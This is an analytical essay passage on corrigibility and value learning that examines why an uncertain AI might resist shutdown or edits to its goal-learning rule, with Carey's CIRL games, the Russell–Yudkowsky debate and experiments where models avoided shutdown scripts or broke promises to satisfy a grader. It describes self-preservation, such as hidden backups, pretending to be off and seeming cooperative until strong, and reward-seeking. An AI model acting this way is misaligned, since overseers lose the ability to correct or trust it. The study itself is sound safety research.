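G assigns a number to every complete history. The designers fixed those numbers when they wrote the meta-utility function. The AI's observations can rule out histories, but they don't change the numbers. The learning agent therefore has a fixed goal, G, and is unsure about some facts. Once it has all the evidence, G assigns each remaining history the same number that T does.

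Yudkowsky's example in the Astral Codex Ten exchange is an AI told to maximise staples if snow is purple and paperclips otherwise. When it looks at some snow, it becomes a paperclip maximiser. Before it looks, it is unsure of its goal only in that it doesn't know the colour of snow, and it has as much reason to protect itself then as it does afterwards.

Arbital's comparison with a fixed goal applies only to the AI's attitude to correction. An AI that knows T can start work at once, while one still learning T will avoid actions that might turn out to be mistakes. The learning AI's programmers might reasonably find it careful and inquisitive, and not discover its attitude to shutdown until they try to switch it off.

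### Why it protects the rule as well

If programmers cannot persuade the AI to give up its goal, they might try to change the meta-utility function that produces the goal. But that would replace G, and the AI uses G to evaluate the change.

Suppose the rule for the valley ties the right goal to what the programmers preferred on the first day. They later decide it should have depended on what the valley's residents prefer. The AI knows nothing yet about either group's preferences and thinks they are as likely to disagree as to agree. If it keeps the old rule and scans the programmers, it expects 85. If it accepts the new rule, it will scan the residents just as carefully, but the goal it then adopts has only an even chance of being right by the old rule, which is worth 50, or 40 after the effort of the scan. Even if the two groups agreed nine times out of ten, the edit would be worth only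 76. Because both figures are below 85, the AI resists the edit even though it doesn't yet know which goal the old rule supports.

More evidence doesn't help, because no fact about the world shows that one meta-utility function is the correct one. *Am I understanding the problem of fully updated deference correctly?* points out that an alien species would update its beliefs about facts in the same way as we do, but would write a different meta-utility function. The AI may learn that its programmers regret the function they wrote, but that function counts only the preferences they had on the first day.

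The designers could write a rule that counts later edits, so that the right goal is whatever the latest version specifies. But that would make the learning process riggable and give the AI a reason to influence the edits. Without a provision like this, Yudkowsky expects the same resistance even from an AI with an excellent rule. Such an AI "still wouldn't let you edit the meta utility function".

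### Could the AI believe it has nothing more to learn?

The AI refuses shutdown because it expects to learn more, so designers might try to make it believe that no observation could reveal which goal is right. This faces the dilemma described earlier. If people would behave differently depending on which goal is right, the AI can learn by watching them. If they would behave the same way regardless, it can copy them without shutting down.

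If people's behaviour is informative enough to justify deference, it is also informative enough to learn from, so there is no safe middle ground. Let *q* be the chance that people pursue the right goal, and suppose they score 60 if they do and 0 if they don't. The AI can watch which goal they pursue without losing any score, then pursue it more skilfully.

| *q* | Shut down | Compromise without watching | Watch people, then pursue the same goal |
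|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 | 55 | 50 |
| 80% | 48 | 55 | 80 |
| 95% | 57 | 55 | 95 |
| 100% | 60 | 55 | 100 |

A higher *q* makes deferring to people more valuable, but it also makes watching them more valuable. Shutting down beats the compromise only when *q* is above about 92%, and at that level watching people is worth far more than either.

The dilemma has gaps, though, because it assumes that the AI can see the informative behaviour while it is still on. If people will reveal what they want only after the AI is off, for example in a vote they have agreed to hold then, it has to shut down for that information to come out. A capable AI might avoid shutting down by predicting the vote or pretending to be off. Arbital mentions that an AI could leave a hidden backup of itself running while the original hardware shuts down.

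The other gap is that the AI may be unable to copy what people do. If every candidate goal gives weight to people governing themselves, an AI that imposes the laws people would have passed does not achieve the same thing as letting them pass those laws. But that protection comes from the content of the candidate goals, so the AI would have the same reason to respect self-government if it knew its goal exactly.

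### What a request to shut down might change

Thorstad objects that Thornley's theorem describes an agent whom nobody has asked to shut down. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. For an AI, a shutdown request from worried people is evidence that continuing to run may be catastrophic, and an AI that cares about their preferences may also dislike disobeying them. Thorstad thinks that anyone who expects an AI to resist such a request must explain why it would be so confused about human preferences, or so indifferent to them.

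Suppose a shutdown request convinces the AI that staying on has some chance of ending in a disaster worth −100. On these figures, the AI prefers to shut down if that chance is above about 14%. An AI that was about to do something drastic might well believe the risk was that high, but it could respond by dropping the drastic plan and continuing only to study. For the request to work, the AI must believe that even careful investigation is too likely to end in disaster.

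Few decision-makers believe that their own reasoning will still fail after they have taken a shutdown request into account. Arbital asks why an AI would believe this, and compares the self-doubt it would need to a puzzle called Death in Damascus. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* similarly says that the AI must not lose its understanding that it may be flawed as it learns more and corrects its mistakes. Although it is easy to write down a toy reasoner that never updates certain beliefs, it would be much harder to build a capable general reasoner that becomes confident about most things but never about its own judgement.

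Thorstad's other point is that the AI may dislike disobeying, which it could do without doubting itself. This dislike works like the penalty R in the earlier calculation, so its effect depends on how much is at stake. An agent that disliked disobeying enough would shut down when asked. The theorem wouldn't apply to that agent, because Thornley assumes that the agent doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button.

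### Slow learning, weak agents and restarts

Suppose the AI would need 30 years to learn its goal, while people could achieve their 60 straight away. If it values distant results as much as immediate ones, it expects 85 and refuses to shut down. If it discounts the future by 1% a year, the 85 is worth 63 now, and it still refuses. At 3% a year, the 85 is worth 34, and the AI shuts down. The two options are equal at a rate of about 1.2%. Thorstad discusses a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár with a similar condition. They take a reward function under which an agent would shut down, and swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to. The agent then prefers to stay on if it discounts the future only slightly. A patient AI could also let people do as they liked for those 30 years and insist only on staying switched on, so less would be lost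 during the wait.

An AI that people will certainly stop before it can learn anything cannot stay on and gather evidence, so it compares shutting down with acting on what it already knows. It prefers shutdown, by 60 to 55, and in this case its uncertainty does make it willing to shut down. But if there is any chance that resistance would succeed, the AI gains by trying, unless a failed attempt makes matters worse. Suppose people who catch it resisting have to spend effort on containing it and then achieve only 50. The AI then submits if its chance of being caught is above about 71%. That chance falls as the AI becomes more capable, and an AI that expects this has a reason to seem cooperative in the meantime.

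Shutdown may also be temporary. If the AI is 90% sure that its programmers will restart it unchanged, and that it can then learn everything it would have learned anyway, shutting down is worth 0.9 × 85 + 0.1 × 60 = 82.5. Resisting is worth 85, only 2.5 points more, so a slight dislike of disobedience would make it comply. If it expects the programmers to improve its scanner while it is off, so that the restarted AI scores 90, shutting down is worth 87 and it would ask to be shut down.

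The calculation changes if the programmers want to switch the AI off to rewrite its meta-utility function. If the AI is restarted with the residents' preferences in place of the programmers', it scores 40 by the old rule. Shutting down is then worth 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 60 = 42, compared with 85 for staying on. This AI would resist a pause to correct the rule that determines its goal, though it would readily accept one for hardware repairs.

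## What follows if the rule for learning from people is wrong

An AI that resists having its meta-utility function rewritten may be helping its programmers. If the function is right, the goal the AI settles on after seeing all the evidence is what people want. In the valley, such an AI scores 85 after subtracting the effort of its scan, while people who managed to switch it off would score 60. The shutdown would leave them 25 points worse off by their own standards.

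The researcher Ivan Vendrov defends value learning by considering an AI that refuses to shut down because it thinks shutting down would be bad. He argues that if the AI is right, people are better off for its refusal. If it is wrong, it has made a mistake, and he expects more capable AIs to make fewer mistakes. But the meta-utility function partly determines what counts as a mistake, and the AI cannot learn from any fact about the world that its function is wrong.

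The programmers also have to decide whether to switch on such an AI before they know whether its rule is right. Suppose a right rule would score 85, people without the AI would score 60, and nobody can stop the AI once it is on. How sure the programmers need to be that the rule is right depends on how a wrong rule would score.

| Score if the rule is wrong | Confidence in the rule needed to beat 60 |
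|---|---|
| 0 | 71% |
| −100 | 86% |
| −1,000 | 98% |
| −10,000 | 99.8% |

If the shutdown button works and the programmers have enough time to notice the error, a wrong rule would still leave them with about 60, so they could take the chance at almost any level of confidence that the rule is right.

### Learning about the wrong thing

Soares and colleagues imagine an AI that maximises the internal satisfaction of all humans. It might seem correctable for a long time. Suppose it starts by giving everyone opiates. When people complain, it measures their satisfaction again and switches to stimulants. The programmers see an AI that responds to complaints. Soares and colleagues grant that an agent like this can go through "some apparent changes in preference", but its programmers still cannot correct the rule behind those changes.

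Suppose people's satisfaction is 4 out of 10 without drugs, and one drug would raise it to 7 and another to 9. The AI doesn't know which drug is better, so it has something to learn from people. But it is uncertain only about which drug to use, and it prefers either one to being switched off, which would return everyone to 4. If a programmer tells it that satisfaction was the wrong thing to measure, it learns only that this programmer is dissatisfied, and it may raise her dose.

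### A sign error

Ryan Carey turned this problem into a series of small games in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. A robot must choose between a safe path worth 1 and a risky path whose value depends on a number θ. Only the person knows θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. She recommends a path before the robot chooses.

- **True value of the risky path:** 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1.
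- **Value according to a faulty robot:** 2 + 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and 54 if θ is 1.

Nine robots in ten have the true formula, and the tenth has the sign error. A faulty robot is unsure about θ and willing to learn about it from the person, but it does not consider that its formula might be wrong. Since 2 and 54 are both more than 1, it takes the risky path whatever she recommends. In half of the faulty cases, or 5% of all cases, she loses 50. Even if everything else goes as well as it can, her expected result is

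0.45 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.05

The game is not worth playing, whatever advice she gives. Carey then adds a shutdown button, worth 0, partway along the risky path. If the robot can choose whether to obey, the button changes nothing. A faulty robot believes that carrying on is worth at least 2, so it must attribute a shutdown order to one of the random mistakes it expects people to make.

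The button works if Carey hard-codes the robot to obey it. The person can then recommend the safe path every time and press the button if the robot takes the risky one anyway. The person gets 1 from a healthy robot and 0 from a faulty one, for an average of 0.9. But a faulty robot bypasses the button if it can, because the person might press it by accident. Carey also tries rewarding the robot for shutting down, with mixed results.

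| Version of the game | What a faulty robot does | Result for the person |
|---|---|---|
| No button | Takes the risky path | Negative |
| Button, but the robot decides whether to obey | Ignores the order | Negative |
| Button that the robot must obey | Shuts down | 0.9 |
| The same, with a way around the button | Avoids the button | Negative |
| A large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, but so do the healthy robots | 0 |
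| Compensation for shutting down, where avoiding the button has a small cost | Shuts down | 0.9 |
| Compensation for shutting down, where avoiding the button brings a small gain | Avoids the button | Negative |

The small gain in the last row could come from reusing the button's parts. A design that works only when nothing useful can be made from the button is a weak safeguard.

The theorem behind the off-switch game does not protect the person here, because it assumes the robot's beliefs about her wishes are sound. Carey thinks real designers would struggle to meet that condition. Reasoning about every possible world and every possible value is intractable, so they would have to use shortcuts, all of them free of bugs and misunderstandings.

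Carey's faulty robots are an extreme case, though, because they are certain of their formula. They give the true formula a probability of zero, and no number of orders would change that. Suppose a faulty robot instead gave the true formula a probability of 1%, and expected people to order a shutdown by mistake one time in 300. After one order, it would give a 60% probability to the true formula holding and θ being 1. It would then expect about −19 from carrying on, so it would shut down. If it initially gave the true formula only 0.1%, it would ignore the first order but obey a second, as long as it regarded the two as independent.

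### Russell and Yudkowsky

Stuart Russell's argument in the exchange that Astral Codex Ten published in 2022 depends on the difference between a small probability and zero. In his proposal, the AI starts with a weak prior, an initial spread of belief that rules out very little, and gradually converges on what people want. He objects that the AI in the paperclip story is completely certain of something false, which could happen only if its designers had given zero probability to every goal other than filling the universe with paperclips in one of three colours. To Russell, the story merely repeats the familiar point that an AI with a fixed goal won't want people to switch it off.

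He also rejects the charge that learning values only replaces one problem with an equally hard, more abstract one. If someone asks you for the square root of a trillion-digit number, and you write an algorithm for square roots and prove it correct, you have made real progress even though you don't yet know the root.

Yudkowsky agrees that a rule for learning human values is probably much simpler than the values themselves, but he denies that anybody knows such a rule. If someone states one in English, he expects it to be either too vague to mean anything or a rule that he can show "kills you". He thinks that if an AI fully updates using any rule people know how to state, the average of its remaining candidate goals will be so far from human values that maximising it destroys everything people care about.

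He adds that even a perfect rule would only produce what he calls an aligned Sovereign, an AI that acts on its own judgement. People would never have good reason to stop it, but they still couldn't correct it.

Russell mainly asks whether the AI would do well by people, while Yudkowsky mainly asks whether people could fix it if it didn't. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, thinks their disagreement depends on whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of what people want that couldn't be corrected. He thinks Russell's argument makes sense if this couldn't happen, and Yudkowsky's does if it could.

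### What it means to be 0.1% wrong

Alexander thinks Yudkowsky's argument still applies if the AI's goal is only 0.1% different from the true one. Russell replies that such an AI would probably still do much better for people than they could unaided. But he takes "0.1% different" to mean that people get at least 99.9% of the utility that a perfect AI would give them. Alexander means an error in the goal itself, and a small error in the goal can lead to a large loss.

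Suppose people care about 1,000 things, and the AI's goal includes all but one. The AI divides 1,000 units of resources among the 999 things it knows about and spends nothing on the last.

- If the value of each thing is the square root of the resources spent on it, and the values add up, people get 99.95% of the maximum. Russell's reply is then clearly right.
- If people need all 1,000 things, as they need both water and breathable air, so that the scarcest one determines how well they live, they get nothing.

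A short calculation shows what would make Russell's version safe. Let U be the true utility function, U′ the AI's version, and ε the largest difference between them at any outcome. If *x** is the best outcome by U and *x*′ is the best by U′, then

U(*x*′) ≥ U′(*x*′) − ε ≥ U′(*x**) − ε ≥ U(*x**) − 2ε

If the error in the AI's goal is at most ε at every outcome, including outcomes nobody has seen, people lose at most 2ε, however capable the AI is. In the example with water and air, the goal is accurate wherever all 1,000 things are in good supply, which covers everything the programmers are likely to test. It is badly wrong where one is missing, and the AI chooses such an outcome because that frees resources for the other 999.

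### A broad prior is only half of the rule

Vendrov thinks the problem of fully updated deference results largely from a bad prior. As he reads Arbital's example, the AI assigns zero probability to the true human utility function. He would assign it some probability, for instance by using a prior that covers every utility function a computer program could express. He accepts that building an AI that reasons with such a prior might be intractable, but considers that a separate problem. He also accepts that developers may favour AIs that get things done over AIs that are careful to believe only what is true.

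A prior is not enough for learning, however. By Bayes' theorem, the AI's probability for a candidate U*i* after observing people's behaviour *h* is proportional to two factors:

P(U*i* | *h*) ∝ P(U*i*) × P(*h* | U*i*)

The prior is P(U*i*). The other factor is the chance that people would behave as they did if they wanted U*i*. It amounts to a theory of human behaviour, which the designers also have to supply.

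*Human irrationality* (2021) shows how the wrong rule can mislead a robot. In a small grid world, a person can walk to a nearby reward or a larger one further off. She is short-sighted and sees only the nearby reward, so she goes there. A robot that assumes people are roughly rational concludes that she values the nearby reward about as much as the larger one, or more. In these simulations, assuming the wrong kind of irrationality did much more damage to the robot's inferences than the irrationality itself. Some irrational habits even made people's goals easier to infer, as long as the robot modeled them correctly.

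More evidence can make such an error worse. Suppose a robot assumes that people pick the option they value more 90% of the time and that their mistakes are random. In fact, people value the distant option more, but short-sightedness makes them pick the nearby one 80 times out of 100. The robot counts 80 choices as evidence that they value the nearby option more and 20 as evidence against, and each of the 60 surplus choices multiplies the odds by nine. After 100 choices, the odds are 9⁶⁰ to 1, or about 10⁵⁷ to 1, in favour of the wrong conclusion, though the truth still has a probability above zero.

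*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) examines robots that are wrong about which options a person had. A shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging. The robot wrongly assumes she could also see a cheaper, duller packet with more peanuts, so it misjudges her tastes. In the most extreme case, the robot takes a person's choice to be the worst possible one for her true goal, and moves strongly towards the opposite goal. The damage varies a lot with the type of mistake, so designers who can't avoid mistakes may be able to choose less harmful ones.

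### A complete record of behaviour

In Arbital's *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Paul Christiano argues against the hope that enough data would fix the theory of behaviour too. He imagines an AI with unlimited computing power and a table that lists what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. The AI has to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He considers this problem wide open, even though it leaves out most of the practical difficulties.

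The table would let the AI predict the person perfectly, and so imitate her perfectly. To do better than she does, the AI must decide which of her actions were mistakes, and the table doesn't show that. If she always takes the nearby reward, she may like it more, or she may be short-sighted. She may also be perverse, wanting the more distant reward but reliably doing the opposite of what would get it. All three explanations fit the same table. Choosing the simplest doesn't help, because "she wanted to do whatever she did" is simpler than any account of her weaknesses.

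An AI could dismantle its programmers, learn everything about them, and still get their values wrong. A full scan of a brain would give it something like Christiano's table, along with the machinery that produced the entries. The machinery might help, for instance by showing that the person never noticed the reward further off. But a brain has no part labelled "values", so the AI would still need a rule for telling a goal from a habit. Christiano suspects that progress in cognitive science might end with the answer that the question "wasn't well defined".

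He does think the approach works in narrow domains such as driving from one place to another, where people behave almost rationally and a simple model of their errors is about right. He doesn't think designing a city is such a domain. By Christiano's account, Russell accepts that the problem may be hard to solve for arbitrarily capable AI, but hopes cognitive science will advance fast enough that designers always have a good enough rule for current systems. Christiano finds this mostly plausible as a stopgap. Vendrov largely agrees with Christiano, and thinks critics of value learning should argue about goal inference directly because the debate about deference confuses people.

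### People who are still finding out what they want

Russell has since co-written a paper on one part of the problem, which is that people often do not yet know what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tries a range of film genres before deciding that she likes thrillers most. The paper is about what an observer can infer from her choices along the way.

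How much an observer can infer about a person's preferences depends on how she learns. If the observer knows only that she is a no-regret learner, meaning that her average loss from imperfect choices shrinks towards zero, it can work out her best option by assuming that she likes whatever she chose last. But it can't in general recover how much she values the other options. The proof uses someone who makes the same choice every time. A diner who orders soup every day may love soup and hate everything else on the menu, or she may like all the dishes equally.

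If an AI knows only which outcome people like most, it cannot tell how bad the alternatives are when that outcome is unavailable. Its second-best plan could be a mild disappointment or a disaster, and it needs to know which to decide whether to accept a shutdown.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues get a better result by assuming that she chooses an option more often the more she values it. Suppose that she orders a dish about 2.7 times as often as one she values one unit less. If in the long run she orders soup 60% of the time, salad 30% and liver 10%, then soup is worth about 0.7 units more to her than salad, and salad about 1.1 units more than liver. As the observer sees more choices, its average error shrinks towards zero. The researchers concede that real people don't fit this model exactly, since they would have to judge the value of every option perfectly.

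Some departures from the model are harmless. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that if the observer is wrong only about how random a person's choices are, the values it infers are her true values multiplied by the same positive factor, which leaves her preferences unchanged. Under some further assumptions, a demonstrator who is slightly mistaken about the task causes only a limited error in what the observer infers.

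### Do small errors stay small?

A slightly wrong theory of human behaviour can lead to very wrong values, which considerably weakens Russell's position. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong and Bhatia, 2022) shows that small biases in behaviour can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. But the researchers designed these biases to do as much damage as possible. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward has an upper limit proportional to the error in the theory. They checked their results on control tasks with simulated and human data.

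This is probably the best technical evidence for Russell's hope that better cognitive science will lead steadily to better-behaved AI. It is less reassuring about a highly capable AI that searches a vast range of outcomes for whatever scores highest by its own version of the goal. An outcome can score highly because of an error in that version, so the AI can find harmful cases without anyone designing them.

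An AI does not always need the exact goal, though. In the discussion under *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain*, a commenter points out that a household robot can be useful without finding the ideal cleaning schedule, as long as it cleans fairly regularly. An AI with modest tasks can tolerate many errors that would be fatal in one remaking the world.

The robot can also ask about what it doesn't know. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a robot that learns from demonstrations, some of which reveal little about certain features of the task. The robot explains in plain language what it thinks the person wants, so that she can see the gaps and give more demonstrations to fill them. This is the cautious, inquisitive behaviour that Russell describes. Asking helps with features that the robot already knows might matter. If the designers left a feature out, the person may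 notice the omission in the robot's explanation, but the robot has no way to record her answer.

A deeper objection is that there may be no true utility function for the prior to include. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that assistance games allow for uncertainty about which utility function a person has, but not about whether she has one. If some values are incommensurable, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin held, no single scale ranks them all. Alexander makes a similar point about himself in Astral Codex Ten. His behaviour on the day he wrote the post might suggest that he likes to write and delete articles while frowning, and on his worst days he has wished that the world didn't exist. Someone has to decide which of these facts count towards his utility function. So designers cannot make the rule safe just by including every possible utility function, because they must still say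 what would make one of them right. The objection doesn't refute Russell, who needs only a goal that serves people well.

### Does permanent deference ask for the impossible?

Some defenders of value learning think no rational agent could do what the critics demand, which is to let people change its mind forever and never conclude that they are confused or lying. The defenders say a good Bayesian never reduces any probability to zero, and keeps listening as long as people correct it with good reason. They also doubt that an AI should always defer to whoever controls it, since a criminal or a dictator might gain control. And they argue that an AI too stubborn to reconsider would reason poorly, so people could probably outwit it.

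An AI can be wrong about values without reasoning any worse about facts, contrary to an assumption in the last argument. It can predict exactly when people will protest, what they will say and how they will try to stop it, while misjudging whether the protest matters. Its successful predictions then make it more confident in its model of people, without testing the part that is wrong.

Some researchers had proposed that a robot should obey people for a trial period and then check how well its model predicts their choices. If the model does badly, the robot defers to people from then on. Carey imagines a robot that mistakes a good action and a bad action for the same action. The person picks the good one throughout the trial, so the robot's predictions all appear correct and it passes the test. It then takes over and performs the bad action every time. If the good action was shutting down,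 the robot would permanently ignore shutdown orders while believing that it was doing what people had shown it.

The defenders are right that an agent which acts on its best judgement cannot also defer without limit. But this supports Yudkowsky's conclusion as much as theirs. If uncertainty about values can produce only temporary deference, then people who want a shutdown button that still works once the AI is confident about those values must get it from another part of the design.

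### What evidence would bear on it

The main dispute is whether designers can write a rule whose errors the AI will discover from evidence while people can still stop it. A broad prior is necessary but far from sufficient, because the AI also needs a theory of human behaviour that does not lead it to confident conclusions when the theory fails.

Experiments can test parts of this. Researchers could give an AI a deliberately faulty theory of how people behave, hide the true goal from it, and see whether more evidence brings it closer to that goal or only makes it more certain. They could then let it pursue what it has learned in unfamiliar conditions, where a missing value would start to matter. Russell's view would gain support if the errors shrank under many different faulty theories and stayed small when the AI searched hard for high scores. If AIs regularly settled on wrong goals and explained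 away the objections, that would favour Yudkowsky. Results so far are mixed, and they come from tasks much simpler than those a highly capable AI would take on.

Testing the finished AI is harder, because nobody has a copy of the true human utility function to compare with its goal. Researchers would have to infer the goal from the AI's behavior. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the usual methods fail when the AI can tell it is being evaluated. An AI that acts differently in tests can produce the same results under many different goals, so a finite number of tests may not be enough to identify its goal.

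## Whether actual AI systems reason this way

Researchers can infer an AI's goal from its behaviour only if the AI has a reasonably stable goal. The sixth premise of Yudkowsky's argument is the stronger claim that the AI maximises expected utility, or comes close enough for the other premises to describe it.

### Why a capable AI might become a maximiser

An agent with inconsistent preferences can lose things it values and get nothing in return. Suppose the AI that manages the valley prefers a plantation to a mixed forest, a wilderness to a plantation, and a mixed forest to a wilderness, and will pay 1 point for each change to a plan it prefers. Starting with a mixed forest, it pays to switch to a plantation, then to a wilderness, then back to a mixed forest. It now has the same forest and 3 fewer points, and anyone who collects the payments can offer the same trades again, in what philosophers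 call a money pump.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that an agent chooses as if it were maximising expected utility if its preferences meet four conditions, all of which *The Veto Variable* lists among its own assumptions:

- **Completeness.** Of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity.** If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C. The AI in the money pump violates this.
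- **Continuity.** If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Independence.** Mixing two options with the same chance of a third doesn't change which of them it prefers.

The threat of a money pump is a weaker argument for complete preferences than for transitive ones. An AI may be unable to rank a plantation against a wilderness, with or without a small bonus added to the plantation. It might then swap the plantation and bonus for the wilderness, and the wilderness for the plantation without the bonus. But it can avoid this loss without ranking everything, by refusing any option worse than one it has already given up. *The Veto Variable* acknowledges that its argument doesn't cover agents with incomplete preferences, which Thornley proposes creating deliberately so that they can be shut down safely.

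Training may push AI systems towards maximising even if the theorems don't force them to. Suppose a long task contains 50 obstacles. A model that gets past each one 98% of the time finishes the task 36% of the time, while one that gets past each 99.9% of the time finishes it 95% of the time. On a task with one obstacle, their success rates differ by less than two percentage points. Training on long tasks therefore strongly rewards persistence, and the model may treat a safety restriction as one more obstacle. But a persistent model can still stop when its task is done, and need not have any goal that carries over to the next one.

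Developers also have a good reason to reward results. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, point out that a designer could then reward an AI for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it. They prove that under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a fixed objective of this kind tends to cause a catastrophe, whereas simple or random behaviour is safe. For example, a robot with an untrained neural network just falls over, while a superintelligent robot that maximised an arbitrary score might rearrange the world to raise that score.

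Marklund and colleagues say their results cover any objective that modern AI development produces, but their theorem assumes that the agent picks whatever plan scores highest, so it can't show that training creates such agents. Developers use scores to adjust a model's behaviour, but the model may earn high scores through many habits without pursuing the score or any other single goal. The model is also trained partly by imitating human text, which rewards particular actions rather than their results.

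### Any behaviour maximises something

"This AI maximises a utility function" predicts nothing by itself, because some utility function fits any behaviour whatsoever. Take any agent, and define its utility over complete histories *h* like this:

U(*h*) = 1 if every action in *h* is the one the agent would in fact take, and 0 otherwise

The agent scores the maximum whatever it does. The same construction works for a thermostat, a stone, and an AI that always shuts down when asked.

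It even makes the victim of the money pump rational, since a utility function can rank trading in circles and paying for it above everything else. The money pump is a problem only for an agent that cares about which forest it ends up with and how much money it has left, and doesn't value the trades themselves.

So the sixth premise needs a stronger reading, in which the AI's utility function is simple enough that we can use it to predict what the AI will do in new situations, and mostly concerns results in the world rather than the AI's own conduct. An AI whose utility function mainly rewarded obeying orders would also be a maximiser, but it would have no reason to take its programmers apart.

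Researchers have devised formal measures of how goal-directed a system is. *The Veto Variable* explains that these measures compare the system's behaviour with a chosen set of utility functions. They can show that the system comes close to maximising one of those functions, but not that the function is its actual goal. The paper argues that this limitation doesn't matter much for its purposes, since any goal that takes time to achieve is easier to achieve if nobody steps in.

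*The Veto Variable* also discusses an objection from the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, who considered agents whose desires are chosen at random. He found some bias towards preserving their desires and keeping their options open, but no reason to give better than even odds that they would promote their own survival. The paper replies that an agent with a long-term goal needs to keep running, whatever a random agent would do. But it concedes that knowing the direction of an incentive without its size isn't enough to predict what an agent will do.

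### When to expect resistance to shutdown

Thorstad asks whether the usual arguments show that an AI would resist shutdown when its actions were about to cause a catastrophe. He concludes that each argument needs either a substantial extra assumption or much more evidence.

| Argument for expecting resistance | What else it needs |
|---|---|
| Staying on helps with almost any goal | The agent's other goals, such as respect for people's wishes, do not outweigh this |
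| Thornley's theorem | The agent is badly wrong about what people want, or hardly cares, even after they ask it to stop |
| Krakovna and Kramár's theorem | Training has no effect on how the agent behaves in new situations |
| Tests of current models | The results carry over to situations where a catastrophe is at stake |

Krakovna and Kramár assume that a trained agent is equally likely to have acquired any of the reward functions that would have made it perform perfectly in training. Thorstad counters that someone who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes will probably not steal an unattended albino snake, even if they have never seen one before. He argues that current models generalise similarly, so a model that has learned to honour shutdown requests should usually honour an unfamiliar one.

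Yudkowsky's fifth premise, that the meta-utility function is wrong, is roughly the assumption that Thornley's theorem lacks. Thorstad's criticism does more damage to the claim that this would happen by default. He thinks an AI that doesn't always do what we want is still far from one that causes a catastrophe after people have emphatically warned it not to.

Thorstad also examines an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave 13 models a series of maths problems. Partway through, the researchers told each model that its next request for a problem would run a script that shut it down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided being shut down between 88% and 95% of the time. When the researchers told them to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance fell to 2% only when the researchers told it that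 shutdown had priority over every other instruction.

A team at Google DeepMind later repeated the test on three leading models with clearer instructions. The models stopped resisting when the researchers explained that the way to shut down was to keep asking for the next problem. They also stopped when told that they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. An agent protecting its goal should resist being wiped more than it resists an unexplained interruption, so the original result looks more like confusion about conflicting instructions.

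### What the same pattern would look like in a trained model

No current model is known to hold an explicit list of candidate utility functions with a probability for each, but a model could still behave as if it did. Every useful assistant changes its behaviour when it learns more about what people want, so that alone is weak evidence of such reasoning. Much stronger evidence would be a model that looked for information about people that they had not offered, looked harder when more depended on it, and then ignored their instructions because it expected its own estimate of what they want to be more accurate.

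Researchers could test for this by giving a model a task in which the right result depends on its users' preferences, putting the users' private notes within reach, and having the users ask it not to open them. They could then order the model to stop halfway through the task. If Yudkowsky's description fits, the model should open more notes when the notes are more informative, and be more likely to ignore the order when it still has a lot to learn.

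The closest existing work concerns reinforcement learning, in which a grader, usually automatic, scores a model's outputs and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model may learn to do what people intend, or to work out what the grader rewards and do that. Researchers call the second behaviour reward-seeking. The two can look identical in training because they differ only when the grader rewards something people don't want.

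*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) measures reward-seeking by changing what models believe about the grader. It tests four snapshots of o3 from a single capabilities-focused training run without safety training. The researchers could not simply state the grader's preferences in a prompt, because a capable model may recognise the test. GPT-5.5, for example, treated such a prompt as a test and wrote the code that users preferred.

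The researchers trained copies of each snapshot on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts about what different parties want. One copy learned that the grader rewards one style of code and that users prefer another, and a second copy learned the reverse. If both copies write in the style the grader rewards, they can't just be guessing what users like. An earlier version of the experiment described only one party's preference, and it failed because the models inferred that the other parties would agree.

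The researchers repeated this for three features of coding style and for every pairing of four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, EU law. That took 36 copies of each snapshot, which they tested on 14 sets of coding tasks. The models sided increasingly with the grader from the early snapshots to the late ones, while the balance between the other parties changed comparatively little.

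The next task involves something more serious than coding style. A model has to promise its supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then finds that it can't finish the job without the tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Snapshot | Believes the grader rewards finishing and leadership wants honesty | Believes the grader rewards honesty and leadership wants the job finished |
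|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The change of belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early snapshot and by about 68 in the late one. In one case, the late model recalled that leadership regards any broken commitment as a failure, concluded that the grader wouldn't pass an honest answer, and broke its promise.

The late model therefore seems to have a working picture of one of its overseers and to use it against the known wishes of another, which is part of what Yudkowsky describes. But the grader's verdict is more like the second rule in the valley, on which the right goal is whatever the programmers say, than like evidence about a deeper goal the model is unsure of. The invented documents also told the model what the grader wanted, so the experiment didn't measure how far it would go to find out. And the same tendency made it keep its promise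 91% of the time when it believed honesty would be rewarded, so developers could still steer such a model as long as they had a good grader and the model expected that grader to evaluate it.

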